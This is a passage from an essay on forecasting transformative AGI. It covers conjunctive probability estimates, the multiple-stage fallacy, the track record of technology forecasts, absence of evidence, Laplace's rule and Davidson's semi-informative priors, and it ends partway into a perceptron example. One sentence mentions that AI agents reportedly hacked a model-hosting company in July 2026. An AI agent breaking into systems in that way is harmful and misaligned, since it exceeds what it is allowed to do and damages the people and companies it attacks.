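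The other situation is a bottleneck, a step that probably has only one workable method. Gwern compares two proposals for producing human genomes with many chosen traits. Iterated embryo selection would require turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again over many generations, and he suspects there is only one effective way to do that. Genome synthesis would build the DNA from scratch, and chemists have several competing methods. Iterated embryo selection had a considerable head start, but he bet on synthesis because its developers could switch methods if they got stuck.

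### Ten steps to transformative AGI

In 2023, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders wrote *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, a conjunctive forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI), for an Open Philanthropy essay contest. AGI is roughly a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. By transformative AGI, they meant AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less.

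They listed ten things that would all have to go right, and estimated the chance of each on the assumption that the earlier ones had:

| What has to happen by 2043 | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| They find a way for it to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for work equal to a person's | 16% |
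| Companies make cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electric power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |

The ten numbers multiply to 0.4%. Their geometric mean, which is the right average for a product, is about 58%. An overall chance of 10% would require an average of 79%, and the two authors thought figures that high were unreasonable.

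Events have tested some of these steps, chip production most clearly, but settled none. Wiblin (2026) reported in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that technology companies were spending perhaps $600 billion on AI infrastructure that year and that the world's computing power for AI was tripling annually. But the number of machines that print advanced chips was growing by only 20% a year, and the price of renting a 2022 Nvidia chip had risen by half since December. Companies have been willing to pay for the expansion, but they may not be able to get enough machines.

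The evidence on fast learning is more mixed. One author argued that an AI learns quickly when a computer can simulate the task and score the result, as it can for the board game Go. He struggled to imagine an AI becoming the world's best swimming instructor by practising on children. AI has since made some of its fastest progress in software, where a program can automatically check whether code works. This progress fits his distinction, so it is weak evidence about learning physical work.

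Wiblin estimates that Anthropic charges more than twice what it spends to answer a request. AI can therefore do some paid work at a profit, but the definition requires it to do nearly all paid work.

The remaining steps involve avoiding bad events, and a forecaster can partly update their probabilities as the years pass. If the 30% risk of a derailing war were spread evenly over twenty years, three years without one would raise the chance of avoiding it from 70% to about 74%. Regulation and AI-caused delay may have become more likely. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement asking for ways to manage the speed of development, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

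### What routes and hidden steps do to the total

A simpler example shows how much a forecast depends on alternative routes. Suppose a goal has five necessary and independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success. The chance that all five succeed is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

Now suppose each step has three independent routes, each with a 50% chance of success. A step fails only if all three routes fail, so its chance of success is 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%. The chance that all five steps succeed is then 0.875⁵, or about 51%. But if the forecaster has missed a sixth necessary step with a 50% chance of success, the true figure is half that, about 26%.

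These figures change if the steps or routes tend to succeed and fail together. Suppose funding is equally likely to be generous or poor. Each route has an 80% chance of success with generous funding and a 20% chance with poor funding, so its overall chance is still 50%. The table compares the two sets of assumptions.

| Goal | All routes independent | All routes share one funding outcome |
|---|---|---|
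| Five steps, one route each | 3% | 16% |
| Five steps, three routes each | 51% | 49% |
| The same, plus one unlisted step with one route | 26% | 39% |

With one route per step, correlation raises the chance of completing all five steps from 3% to 16%, because funding that helps one step succeed also helps the other four. Correlation between routes to the same step lowers the chance, because the routes are more likely to fail together. If each step had its own source of funding, shared by its three routes, that step's chance would fall from 87.5% to 74%, and the chance for all five would fall from 51% to 22%. When one funding outcome affects every route to every step, the two effects nearly cancel, and the chance falls only from 51% to 49%.

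Correlation between the steps also means that an unlisted step reduces the chance of a breakthrough by less. If the five listed steps have all succeeded, funding was probably generous, so the unlisted sixth step will probably succeed too.

An unlisted route could help far more if it bypassed the whole plan than if it only added another way to complete one step. A fourth independent route to one of the five steps would raise the overall chance only from 51% to 55%, because that step was already likely to succeed. But if the original plan has a 3% chance, an independent 20% chance of reaching the goal without any of the five steps would raise the total to over 22%.

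### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term *multiple-stage fallacy* for a common way of getting a very low probability by multiplying the probabilities of many steps. One of his examples is the American election forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall, and Trump won. Yudkowsky's other example was the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics would work, and Kaufman answers his objections in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016).

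Yudkowsky first objects that people multiply the wrong probabilities. They should estimate the chance of passing each stage by assuming that all the earlier ones went well. If Trump survives four stages that looked like coin tosses, the forecaster has probably misjudged him, and his chance at the fifth should be higher than 50%. Yudkowsky thinks that even people who know this adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing one happen. Kaufman replies that he did use conditional probabilities, but he agrees that it is hard to adjust them enough and accepts this as a reason to trust such estimates less.

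Another objection is that forecasters treat optional stages as necessary. Kaufman says he looked for alternatives and found none likely enough to matter. His estimate assumed that future scientists would scan his brain and run it as a computer simulation, and he gave reviving his body less than a 0.1% chance. Gwern, by contrast, thinks cryonics has many routes to success. Their disagreement is about what freezing does to a brain and what later technology might repair, so the rules of probability can't settle it.

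Yudkowsky also points out that people avoid giving very high or very low probabilities. Anyone who splits a likely event into enough stages can therefore make it look nearly impossible, and a sceptic has a motive to keep splitting. Kaufman admits that he once did something like this. His first model had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, and he later corrected it. He doesn't think he was a motivated sceptic, because he had wanted cryonics to work.

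Kaufman also defends the method in general. Businesses use it to estimate how many people will complete each step towards a purchase, and he says it works much better than guessing the final figure directly. But nobody has data on inventing AGI comparable to what a business can collect by measuring each step with thousands of customers.

Listing many routes to a breakthrough can lead a forecaster to overestimate its chance. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* explains that the chances of mutually exclusive routes add up. If ten such routes each have a true chance of 2%, the total is 20%. A forecaster who gives each route 5% gets a total of 50%, even though no single estimate looks outrageous. According to the essay, people rarely do this sum, and instead say that "the case for X is disjunctive" and leave the inflated total implicit.

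The same disagreement came up over the 0.4% estimate. A commenter compared the estimate to calculating the chance that the sum of five normally distributed quantities will be above its average by requiring all five to be above their own averages. The true chance is 50%, but multiplying the five chances gives 1 in 32. In a sum, a large surplus in one quantity makes up for a shortage in another. Likewise, much more efficient algorithms could make up for a shortage of chips.

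One of the authors replied that they had multiplied conditional probabilities, so their figures already allowed for progress on one step helping the next. That answers Yudkowsky's first objection but not the commenter's. Multiplying conditional probabilities correctly gives the chance that every listed step succeeds, which underestimates the chance of reaching the goal if some steps turn out to be unnecessary. The commenter conceded that the section on running costs had covered algorithms far better than the brain's.

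The 0.4% figure is probably too low for these reasons, but nobody can calculate by how much. Some of the steps are hard to avoid given the definition. For example, an AI can't do nearly all valuable work without capable robots, because so much of that work is physical.

### Which way past forecasts were wrong

Past forecasts give some evidence about whether missed steps or missed routes are more common, which can't be worked out from the arithmetic alone. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) assessed 81 forecasts from the 1990s of what armies would have by 2020, drawn from five sources, including a war novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed, meaning somebody had demonstrated a finished system, offered it for sale or put it into use, even experimentally.

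The average accuracy was 76%, counting partial credit. It was 87% for information technology, such as sensors and command systems, and 65% for physical technology, such as weapons and vehicles.

That is a good record for forecasts made so far ahead, but it doesn't show that surprises were rare. Nearly all were forecasts that something would exist, so most misses were technologies that had not arrived. Kott and Perconti did not count technologies that arrived without being forecast, which they say is perhaps a "far more profound limitation" than the others. Their method could therefore reveal unexpected obstacles but hardly any unexpected successes.

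A study by Fye and colleagues found that only 14% of technology forecasts for eleven or more years ahead were successful. The study counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened close to the stated date. For a forecast twenty years ahead, the event had to come between years 14 and 26. A forecast that a technology will exist by 2020 is much easier to get right, since the technology can arrive at any time before then.

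In 1967 the American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by 2000, including pocket phones and artificial moons to light large areas at night. Richard Albright checked the list in 2002. According to Kott and Perconti, he judged about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications correct, but fewer than about half of those in other fields. Albright suggested that computers were easier to forecast because they were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967. A forecaster could project that trend forward without knowing which inventions would sustain it.

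AI forecasters have more often underestimated progress. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned predictions of scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. The best score at the time was about 7%, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022. The actual score, set by a Google model, was 50.3%. That was close to the score of about 52% they had predicted for 2025, a forecast Steinhardt had considered surprisingly high.

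The contest's website sometimes limited how uncertain a forecast could be. A forecaster who commented on Steinhardt's review of the results, *AI forecasting one year in*, thought there was a 40% chance that this limit had kept the actual score on a benchmark other than MATH outside their range. The earlier MATH results were obtained without having the model write out its reasoning, or sampling many answers and choosing the most common. Researchers later found both methods helpful, but people who had only the earlier results could easily have left them out of their forecasts. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) adds that the experts Steinhardt spoke to had also underestimated progress.

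A larger tournament had a similar result. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. But both underestimated AI progress on the benchmarks MATH, MMLU (multiple-choice exams) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). In 2026, the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* said that recent results suggested the median expert on its current panel was still substantially underestimating progress.

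These errors are not inevitable. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts in one survey were mostly close to the year's benchmark results, although they were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters in the same survey underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue but overestimated how much attention the public would pay to AI. One year is much easier to forecast than twenty. Even so, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), its author's January forecast of how long a software task AI could complete looked clearly too conservative by early March.

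Driverless cars came later than predicted. In 2016 Ford promised to have cars without steering wheels or pedals carrying paying passengers by 2021. It missed that date, and in 2022 it stopped funding the company developing the technology. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area.

Forecasts of human-level AI have also been far too early. In 1965 the computer scientist Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Recent changes in forecasts are weaker evidence, because the outcome is not yet known. Many experts moved their dates for AGI later during 2025, as Lifland's group did, but Wiblin says opinion shifted back toward earlier dates within months, after AI agents became much better at programming.

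Some forecasts fail only because their deadline was too short. State of AI Report's *Predictions*, which grades the report's own yearly forecasts, says its misses were mostly about timing. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. It marked that prediction wrong in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls.

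### Needing everything or needing anything

Psychologists partly explain late projects by the *planning fallacy*, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own plans will take, even when they know that similar plans ran late. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted about 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as possible, and took about 56.

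The planning fallacy helps explain why Ford gave a date that was too early, but not why forecasters were too pessimistic about MATH. A better explanation for the difference is whether success requires everything to work or only one thing.

Suppose five teams build the five parts of a product at the same time. Each part takes either one year or three, with equal chances, so the average part takes two years. The product is ready only when the slowest part is ready, so it takes three years unless all five parts take one year. The chance of all five taking one year is 1 in 32, so the expected wait is 2.94 years.

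Now suppose the five teams are trying separate routes to the same goal, with the same odds. Only one has to succeed, so the goal takes one year unless all five routes are slow, and the expected wait is 1.06 years. If every part and every route took exactly two years, the product and the goal would each take two years. The uncertainty therefore delays the product by almost a year and brings the open-ended goal forward by almost as much, even though the average part or route still takes two years.

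A driverless taxi is a specified product that must cope with heavy rain, roadworks, ambulances and police officers waving traffic through red lights. Engineers who discover an overlooked hazard have one more problem to solve, and handling rain better won't make up for hitting an ambulance. Raising scores on the MATH benchmark is an open-ended goal, since researchers can use whatever method works and ignore those that don't.

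Builders can sometimes turn the first kind of goal into something more like the second. Waymo was able to open before it had solved driving everywhere because it could choose a part of Phoenix where the driving was relatively easy. That launch met a forecast that some company would carry paying passengers without a driver, but not a forecast of cars that could go anywhere.

Building AI agents for programming was also an open-ended goal. Wiblin says that these agents improved dramatically without, as far as he could tell, any progress on capabilities that critics had called necessary, such as continual learning (the ability to keep learning from experience after training). Companies instead used more data and computing power, along with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The agents turned out to be useful to many programmers without continual learning, but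 an AI that has to do a whole job for years may still need it.

An expert can therefore be too pessimistic about benchmarks and still be right to expect AGI late. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires AGI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a system that was far ahead in most occupations but fell short in one would not qualify. The median expert expects AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century.

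The same distinction applies to AI forecasters' allowances for unknown unknowns. Lifland was forecasting a superhuman coder, which would have to do all of a top engineer's programming work, so he had good reason to add time for gaps he had not listed. Cotra was forecasting any AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution, however it worked. An unlisted method could also have produced such an AI, so she had less reason to give unlisted methods no chance.

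## When is "it has not happened yet" evidence that it will not?

If seeing something would make you more confident in a hypothesis, then not seeing it must make you less confident, if only slightly, because your confidence now should be an average of the levels you might have later, weighted by how likely each is. Yudkowsky argued in 2007 that the maxim "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore false. The maxim appears in Rumsfeld's memo, and it would let researchers ignore any record of failure.

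Suppose you give an approach a 50% chance of being workable and a 10% overall chance of succeeding within ten years. Success would raise the chance that it is workable to 100%. Ten years without success must then lower that chance to about 44%, because 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 44.4% = 50%.

Yudkowsky gives the example of Earl Warren, who supported the internment of Japanese Americans in 1942 as attorney general of California. They had committed no sabotage, and Warren called this the most ominous sign of all because it suggested that they were waiting to strike together. But he would surely have taken sabotage as a sign of disloyalty too, and sabotage and its absence can't both support the same suspicion.

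### The chance of success by now

Let *p* be the chance, judged before the work starts, that an approach can reach its goal. Let *d* be the chance that it would have succeeded by now if it can. There are two ways to end up with no success. The approach may be workable but late, which has probability *p*(1 − *d*), or it may be unworkable, which has probability 1 − *p*. Together these come to 1 − *pd*, so the chance that the approach can still work is

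*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*).

With *p* at 50% and *d* at 20%, the answer is 44%, as before. With *d* at 90%, it is 9%. Two people can start with the same opinion of an approach and agree about everything that has happened since, yet reach very different conclusions because they disagree about how soon a workable approach would have delivered.

In the search for Vulcan, *d* was fairly high. Suppose an astronomer in 1859 thought there was an 80% chance that the planet existed and, if it did, a 50% chance that observers would spot it at any one eclipse. The three searches of the 1860s would then have had an 87.5% chance of finding an existing planet, so their failure should have lowered the astronomer's estimate from 80% to 33%.

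Szilard's chain reaction is a case where *d* was low. Nobody produced one between 1934 and 1938, but hardly anyone had tried, because Szilard had failed to interest other physicists in searching for the right element. The lack of a result in those years was very weak evidence against his idea.

People who repeat the maxim may be thinking of cases like Szilard's. The philosopher Elliott Sober has used fossils to defend a careful version of the maxim. If two living species share an ancestor and evolution is gradual, an animal intermediate between them must once have lived. If they don't share one, suppose there is a 10% chance that such an animal lived anyway. Suppose also that a search has a 1% chance of finding a fossil of an intermediate if one lived. Finding one would make the odds of common ancestry ten times higher. Finding nothing would multiply the odds by 0.99 ÷ 0.999, lowering them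 by less than 1%.

Small effects can add up, though. After a hundred independent searches without a fossil, the odds in this example would have fallen by about 60%. They would have fallen much less if the searches shared a reason for failing, such as erosion of the rocks of the right age. In *Fossils, Fishnets, Fine-tuning…and Flaws in Elliott Sober’s Defense of Common Ancestry*, Nunley accepts common ancestry but thinks Sober leaves the most serious challenge from the fossil record unanswered, especially for gradual versions of the theory.

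Another philosopher, Michael Strevens, has suggested a way of reading the maxim that could make it true. He distinguishes having reasons to believe something from having objective evidence for it, and objective evidence requires probabilities with an objective basis. Nobody has measured *d* for an approach to AI, so by this standard an approach's failures so far may not be objective evidence that it can't work, though they can still be a good reason to doubt it.

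Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, notes that researchers who study the distant past often use missing evidence even when *d* is low and they never had much hope of finding anything. He thinks this is justified because it gives them a structure for investigating related hypotheses. In a dispute about AI, a critic who says that thirty years of logic-based programming failed can similarly give others a reason to investigate *d* by finding out how many people worked on it and what computers they had. Until someone does so, the critic's claim isn't much of a reason to lower *p*.

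### The price of a low *d*

A defender can explain away any record of failure by choosing a low enough *d*, as McCarthy in effect did in his reply to Dreyfus. But if a workable approach had little chance of succeeding in the past thirty years, it also has little chance in the next thirty, unless something has changed. The table starts from a *p* of 50% and assumes that the next thirty years will be like the last.

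| *d* for the past thirty years | Chance that the approach can work | Chance that it succeeds in the next thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% | 9% |
| 60% | 29% | 17% |
| 90% | 9% | 8% |

The defender in the top row and the critic in the bottom row disagree strongly about whether the approach can work, but they nearly agree about the next thirty years. No value of *d* gives a chance of success in that period much above 17%. A long record of failure is therefore stronger evidence that the approach won't succeed soon than that it will never succeed.

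A defender who predicts that success will come soon has to argue that the next thirty years will be different, perhaps because far more people are working on the problem or because they have better tools. That is often true, and a critic can check it.

### Counting failures

A forecaster can avoid guessing *d* directly by treating each year of work as a trial. Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the Sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen on each of the past *N* days. He assumed that the daily chance is fixed but unknown, and that every value from 0 to 1 is initially equally likely. His answer, known as *Laplace's rule of succession*, is (*N* + 1) ÷ (*N* + 2). This is the share of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

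For a technology that nobody has built, the same rule gives a chance of success of 1 ÷ (*n* + 2) after *n* failed years. A more general version lets the forecaster choose the chance of success on the first trial. If that chance is 1/*k*, then after *n* failures the chance on the next trial is

1 ÷ (*k* + *n*),

and the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is

*m* ÷ (*k* + *n* + *m* − 1).

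Each failure adds one to the denominator, so a forecaster who started with a large *k* lowers their estimate slowly. Laplace's rule is the case where *k* = 2.

Researchers founded the field of AI at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. If nobody has built AGI in the 70 years since, then *n* = 70. With *k* = 2, the chance that somebody will build it in the next ten years is 10 ÷ 81, or 12%. With *k* = 300, it is 10 ÷ 379, or 2.6%.

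The gap between those figures comes from what the two forecasters believed in 1956. The forecaster who uses Laplace's rule started with a 50% chance of AGI in the first year, and 70 years without it have cut the yearly chance to 1 in 72. The forecaster with *k* = 300 started at 1 in 300 and is now at 1 in 370, a fall of less than a fifth. She is sceptical mainly because she already thought in 1956 that AGI would be hard, and the years of failure have added little to her scepticism.

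Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, worked out this approach in detail for Open Philanthropy, the foundation that also published Cotra's forecast. He defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asked what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and had since heard only how much work was going into AI each year, and that nobody had built AGI yet.

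He first shows why Laplace's rule is a bad choice for such a person. In 1956 it would have given AGI a 91% chance of arriving within ten years. Its answer also depends on how the forecaster divides up time. The chance for the first decade is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

The same fault affects the common rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. Davidson's example is someone who sees a building that has stood for a month and guesses that it will stand for another. The guess leaves out what everybody knows about buildings, just as Laplace's rule leaves out the common knowledge that ambitious research rarely succeeds in its first year.

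### Choosing *k*

Davidson chose *k* by looking at four sets of comparable cases. His priors are "semi-informative" because they use this general knowledge but nothing about how AI systems work or what they have achieved.

| Comparable cases | Chance of success in the first year | Davidson's view of their relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | 1/300 on a cautious reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most informative |
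| Inventions that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| High-impact technologies that research fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

The figure for conjectures comes from AI Impacts' data and matches the half-life of 117 years. Davidson considers these the best data of the four, but he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. For the most relevant class, which has weaker data, he lists 11 successes from fields such as physics and medicine, with a median time of 75 years, and admits that the list omits fields that failed. He tries to correct for this omission with a cautious estimate of 1/300, which gives AGI a 25% chance in its first hundred years.

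He settled on 1/300, with a plausible range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. At the end of 2020, after 64 failures and with 16 years left, *k* = 300 gave a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036. Across the plausible range, the chance was 1.5% to 8.9%.

Davidson also had to decide how quickly failures should change the forecaster's mind. The formula 1 ÷ (*k* + *n*) assumes one imaginary success before the count begins. With *v* imaginary successes, it becomes 1 ÷ (*k* + *n*/*v*). Someone who starts at 1 in 100 and sees 50 failures moves to 1 in 150 if *v* = 1, 1 in 600 if *v* = 0.1, and 1 in 105 if *v* = 10. Davidson thought the drop to 1 in 600 was far too large, since 50 failures are no great surprise to someone who expected a 1% chance each year. He thought the drop to 1 in 105 was too small, and preferred values of *v* between 0.5 and 1.

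Counting failures this way assumes that somebody will eventually build AGI if the work never stops. To allow for the possibility that AGI is impossible, Davidson in effect uses the formula with *p* and *d*. If there is a 20% prior chance that AGI is impossible, *p* is 80%. With *k* = 300, the chance of success within 64 years was 64 ÷ 363, so *d* is about 18%. The chance that AGI is impossible rises only from 20% to 23%. With *k* = 10 it would rise to 67%, and Davidson thinks such a large jump is a strong reason not to make *k* that small.

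### Years or effort

Few people worked on AI for most of the past seventy years. The source Davidson prefers shows the number of AI papers growing by about 11% a year. If the amount of research had grown at that rate since 1956, the first 35 years would account for less than 3% of all the work done by now, and the last ten for about 65%. So when critics cite seventy years of failure, most of their evidence comes from the last decade or two.

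The tools have changed even more. Davidson estimates that the price of computation fell by a factor of about 100 billion between 1956 and 2020. An approach that needs a modern computer could not have succeeded in 1970, however sound it was, so *d* was close to zero in those early years.

The opposite mistake is to count too many early failures. People have arguably tried to automate their work since at least 5000 BC, but technology barely changed in most of those years. Counting them all equally would add almost 7,000 failed years and cut the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2%. Davidson instead weighted each year by the growth of the world economy, which made the whole period before 1956 count as only about 220 modern years. With *k* = 100, the chance by 2036 is then 4%, compared with 8.9% if the count starts in 1956.

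When trials are measured in effort instead of years, the forecaster has to decide how much effort counts as one trial. Davidson rejects the obvious choice, which is to count each year of one person's research as a trial, because the estimated chance of success could then stay the same through a thousand years of failure, when it ought to fall. If research grows by 11% a year, the coming year's work always adds about 11% to everything done before. Once the failures greatly outnumber *k*, the chance of success in that year is therefore about 0.11 ÷ 1.11, or 10%, and it stays there as long as the field keeps growing at that rate.

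Instead he counts each 1% increase in the total amount of research as one trial. This allows for diminishing returns, since the thousandth researcher-year adds less than the tenth. A field that grows by 11% a year gets through about ten such trials annually. He took 4.3% as a typical growth rate for American research, which gives about four trials a year. One year of AI research is therefore worth about two and a half years in an ordinary field. The 64 failed years become 159, the 16 years to 2036 become 40, and with *k* = 300 the chance is

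40 ÷ (300 + 159 + 40 − 1) ≈ 8%.

That is twice the figure for calendar years. On the same assumptions, the chance of AGI in the ten years from 2026 is about 5%, rather than 2.6%.

Davidson's third type of trial is a 1% increase in the most computation that anyone has used to develop a single AI system. He expected this amount to grow very quickly, because computation was getting cheaper and companies were spending more on it. These are his estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from the end of 2020:

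| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more research in total | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computation in the largest system | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The central figure for computation is high partly because Davidson gave half the weight to a much later starting point, when researchers first used as much computation to develop one AI system as it would take to run a human brain for two weeks. Starting later removes most of the failures from the count.

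He then combined the three types of trial, giving each a 30% weight and leaving 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. If nobody had built AGI by the end of 2025, the 8% would fall to 4.6%.

### What the reviewers said

Open Philanthropy asked several academics to review the work. The economist Robin Hanson opens his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by complaining about mathematical papers whose key assumptions are scattered and hard to find. Davidson's final version has a table of assumptions near the beginning and an online tool where readers can enter their own. He also makes clear how much depends on judgement, since he set the weights by intuition and admits that another person could reasonably choose a *k* three times larger or smaller.

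The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser criticised the answer in the draft they read, 7.3%, as too precise. They thought the decimal place hid how vague the inputs were. Davidson agrees that the digits after the first mean little.

Another reviewer objected that a single set of probabilities can't separate risk from ambiguity, since it gives heads a 50% chance both for a coin known to be fair and for one of unknown bias. Davidson's method can represent part of that difference through the number of imaginary successes, because someone who knows less should change their mind faster. But the method doesn't indicate how far a forecaster should trust the starting figure of 1/300.

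The most basic objection is that the model treats AI research as a series of separate attempts, when later work depends on earlier work. As Epoch AI explains in a visual guide, each year in the model is a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. This makes the field's first year the most likely date for AGI, but nobody could have built it in 1956 without the work that followed.

To see how much this matters, Davidson tried a version in which AGI has several independent parts and arrives only when all of them are finished. He kept the chance of AGI in the first hundred years at 25%. The chance by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two parts and to 6.9% with a hundred. Adding parts only moved the chance of success from the early years to later ones, because he had fixed the overall difficulty, which more parts would otherwise increase. Failure in the early years was then unsurprising,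 so it was weaker evidence against later success.

He argues that other reasonable models would change his answer by less than a factor of two, though he calls the argument inconclusive. If he is right, the choice of *k* matters much more than the assumption of separate trials.

### What a count of failures leaves out

Davidson imagines a person isolated since 1956, who doesn't know whether AI researchers are close to their goal. Davidson left that information out on purpose, to find a starting point that other evidence could then adjust. Anyone who treats the starting point as a forecast ignores the evidence about how close researchers are.

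Checking only whether a capability has been reached can hide a lot of progress toward it. The best score on the MATH benchmark rose sevenfold between 2021 and 2022, but a forecaster who only asked each year whether a model had scored 90% would have recorded two failures and become more pessimistic.

Partial results can also justify more pessimism than a count of past failures does. In 2020, AI systems did well at many narrow tasks but could not run a company or do scientific research on their own. Davidson thought this made AGI in the next few years less likely than his formula implied. His more extreme example is settling Mars. We would see obvious preparations long before anyone built a large colony there, and we see none, so we can rule out such a colony in the next few years without counting failures.

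When someone can measure progress directly, Davidson recommends extrapolating it instead. People could forecast the number of transistors on a chip this way, because it had grown steadily for decades. With AGI, nobody agrees on what to measure or how much work remains.

Counting the finished parts doesn't solve this. In an appendix, Davidson supposes that AGI has many independent parts and applies Laplace's rule to each. If one part is still missing after 64 years, there is a 20% chance that someone will complete it by 2036. If three are missing, the chance of completing all three by then is 0.2³, or 0.8%. That chance is the same whether AGI has three parts in total or a thousand, because the parts are independent and finishing 997 of them is no evidence about the other three.

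If researchers had solved 997 of 1,000 problems with one family of methods, most people would expect those methods to help with the remaining three. They might be wrong, since those three could be unsolved precisely because the methods don't suit them. A forecaster therefore has to look at how the unsolved problems relate to the solved ones.

### New components

Vladimir Nesov, a frequent commenter on the forum LessWrong, has proposed a different way to judge how long a search has gone on. Researchers often make progress by combining existing components, including theories and earlier inventions, before they understand why the combination works. An expert with good intuition can find simple experiments of this kind. But if a field has had no new components for a while and researchers have tried many experiments, the simple ones have probably run out. Further progress will then need more complicated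 experiments, which nobody can design without a deeper understanding.

If researchers have ten components, they can combine them in 45 different pairs. Once they have tried all 45 without success, they have no pairs left to try. An eleventh component creates ten new pairs, and the 45 failures are not direct evidence about any of them.

Nuclear physics in 1933 fits this well. In nearly all the experiments Rutherford reviewed in his Leicester speech, physicists had bombarded atoms with charged particles. The relevant component was the neutron, and they had known about it for only one of the 25 years of failure since 1908.

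Nesov thought the recent wave of AI research had produced many new components, some by accident, because larger models had abilities nobody had predicted. Researchers had not had time to try them all, so he expected more advances than usual for at least a few years. He couldn't say what those advances would be, and he knew of no theory that settled whether the wave would reach AGI before it ran out. The writer he was answering, who gave AGI a 3–10% chance within about 10 to 15 years, agreed that the wave was special but did not think it was clearly leading to AGI.

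Nesov also said he could become more pessimistic and start to lower his estimate once larger models stopped showing new abilities, once they became too expensive to build, or after a year or two without a significant breakthrough. These conditions make his position easier to test than McCarthy's. But "significant" is vague, and a defender who counts every small improvement as significant will never have to admit that the field has stalled.

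A new component also doesn't restore the original odds. Suppose nine earlier components each raised the same hopes and none led to the goal. A forecaster could count components instead of years. If she gave the first one a 1 in 10 chance, the formula gives the tenth 1 ÷ (10 + 9), or about 5%. She would have good reason to go higher if the new component had already done things the other nine never did.

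## How can a temporary shortfall be told from a sign that an approach cannot work?

Counting the years an approach has failed ignores why it failed. People who follow a field usually know more than the count. They may know that the computers were too slow, or that someone has proved a theorem about the method, and these facts should change their opinion of the approach by very different amounts. Five questions help sort such facts, and the history of AI has a good example for each.

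### Is there a proof, and what does it cover?

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built a learning machine called the perceptron. It computes many simple features of a picture, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results, and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. An operator trains it by showing it examples, and the machine adjusts its weights after each wrong output. Mathematicians proved that this procedure eventually finds suitable weights if any exist.

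Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, asked when they exist. The usual illustration is *exclusive-or*, the task of answering yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. Let the inputs be *x* and *y*, each 0 or 1, with weights *a* and *b* and threshold *t*. The machine answers yes when *ax* + *by* is greater than *t*, so it has to meet four conditions:

- With both inputs off, it must say no, so 0 ≤ *t*.
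- With only *x* on, it must say yes, so *a* > *t*.
- With only *y* on, it must say yes, so *b* > *t*.
- With both on, it must say no, so *a* + *b* ≤ *t*.

Adding the two middle conditions gives *a* + *b* > 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *a* + *b* is greater than *t*. This contradicts the last condition, so no weights work, however long the training goes on.

We can add two more units between the inputs and the output, in what is called a hidden layer. The first turns on if *x* + *y* is above 0.5, and the second if *x* + *y* is above 1.5. The output unit subtracts the second unit's value from the first's and outputs yes if the result is above 0.5.

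| Inputs | "At least one" unit | "Both" unit | Difference | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| One on | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
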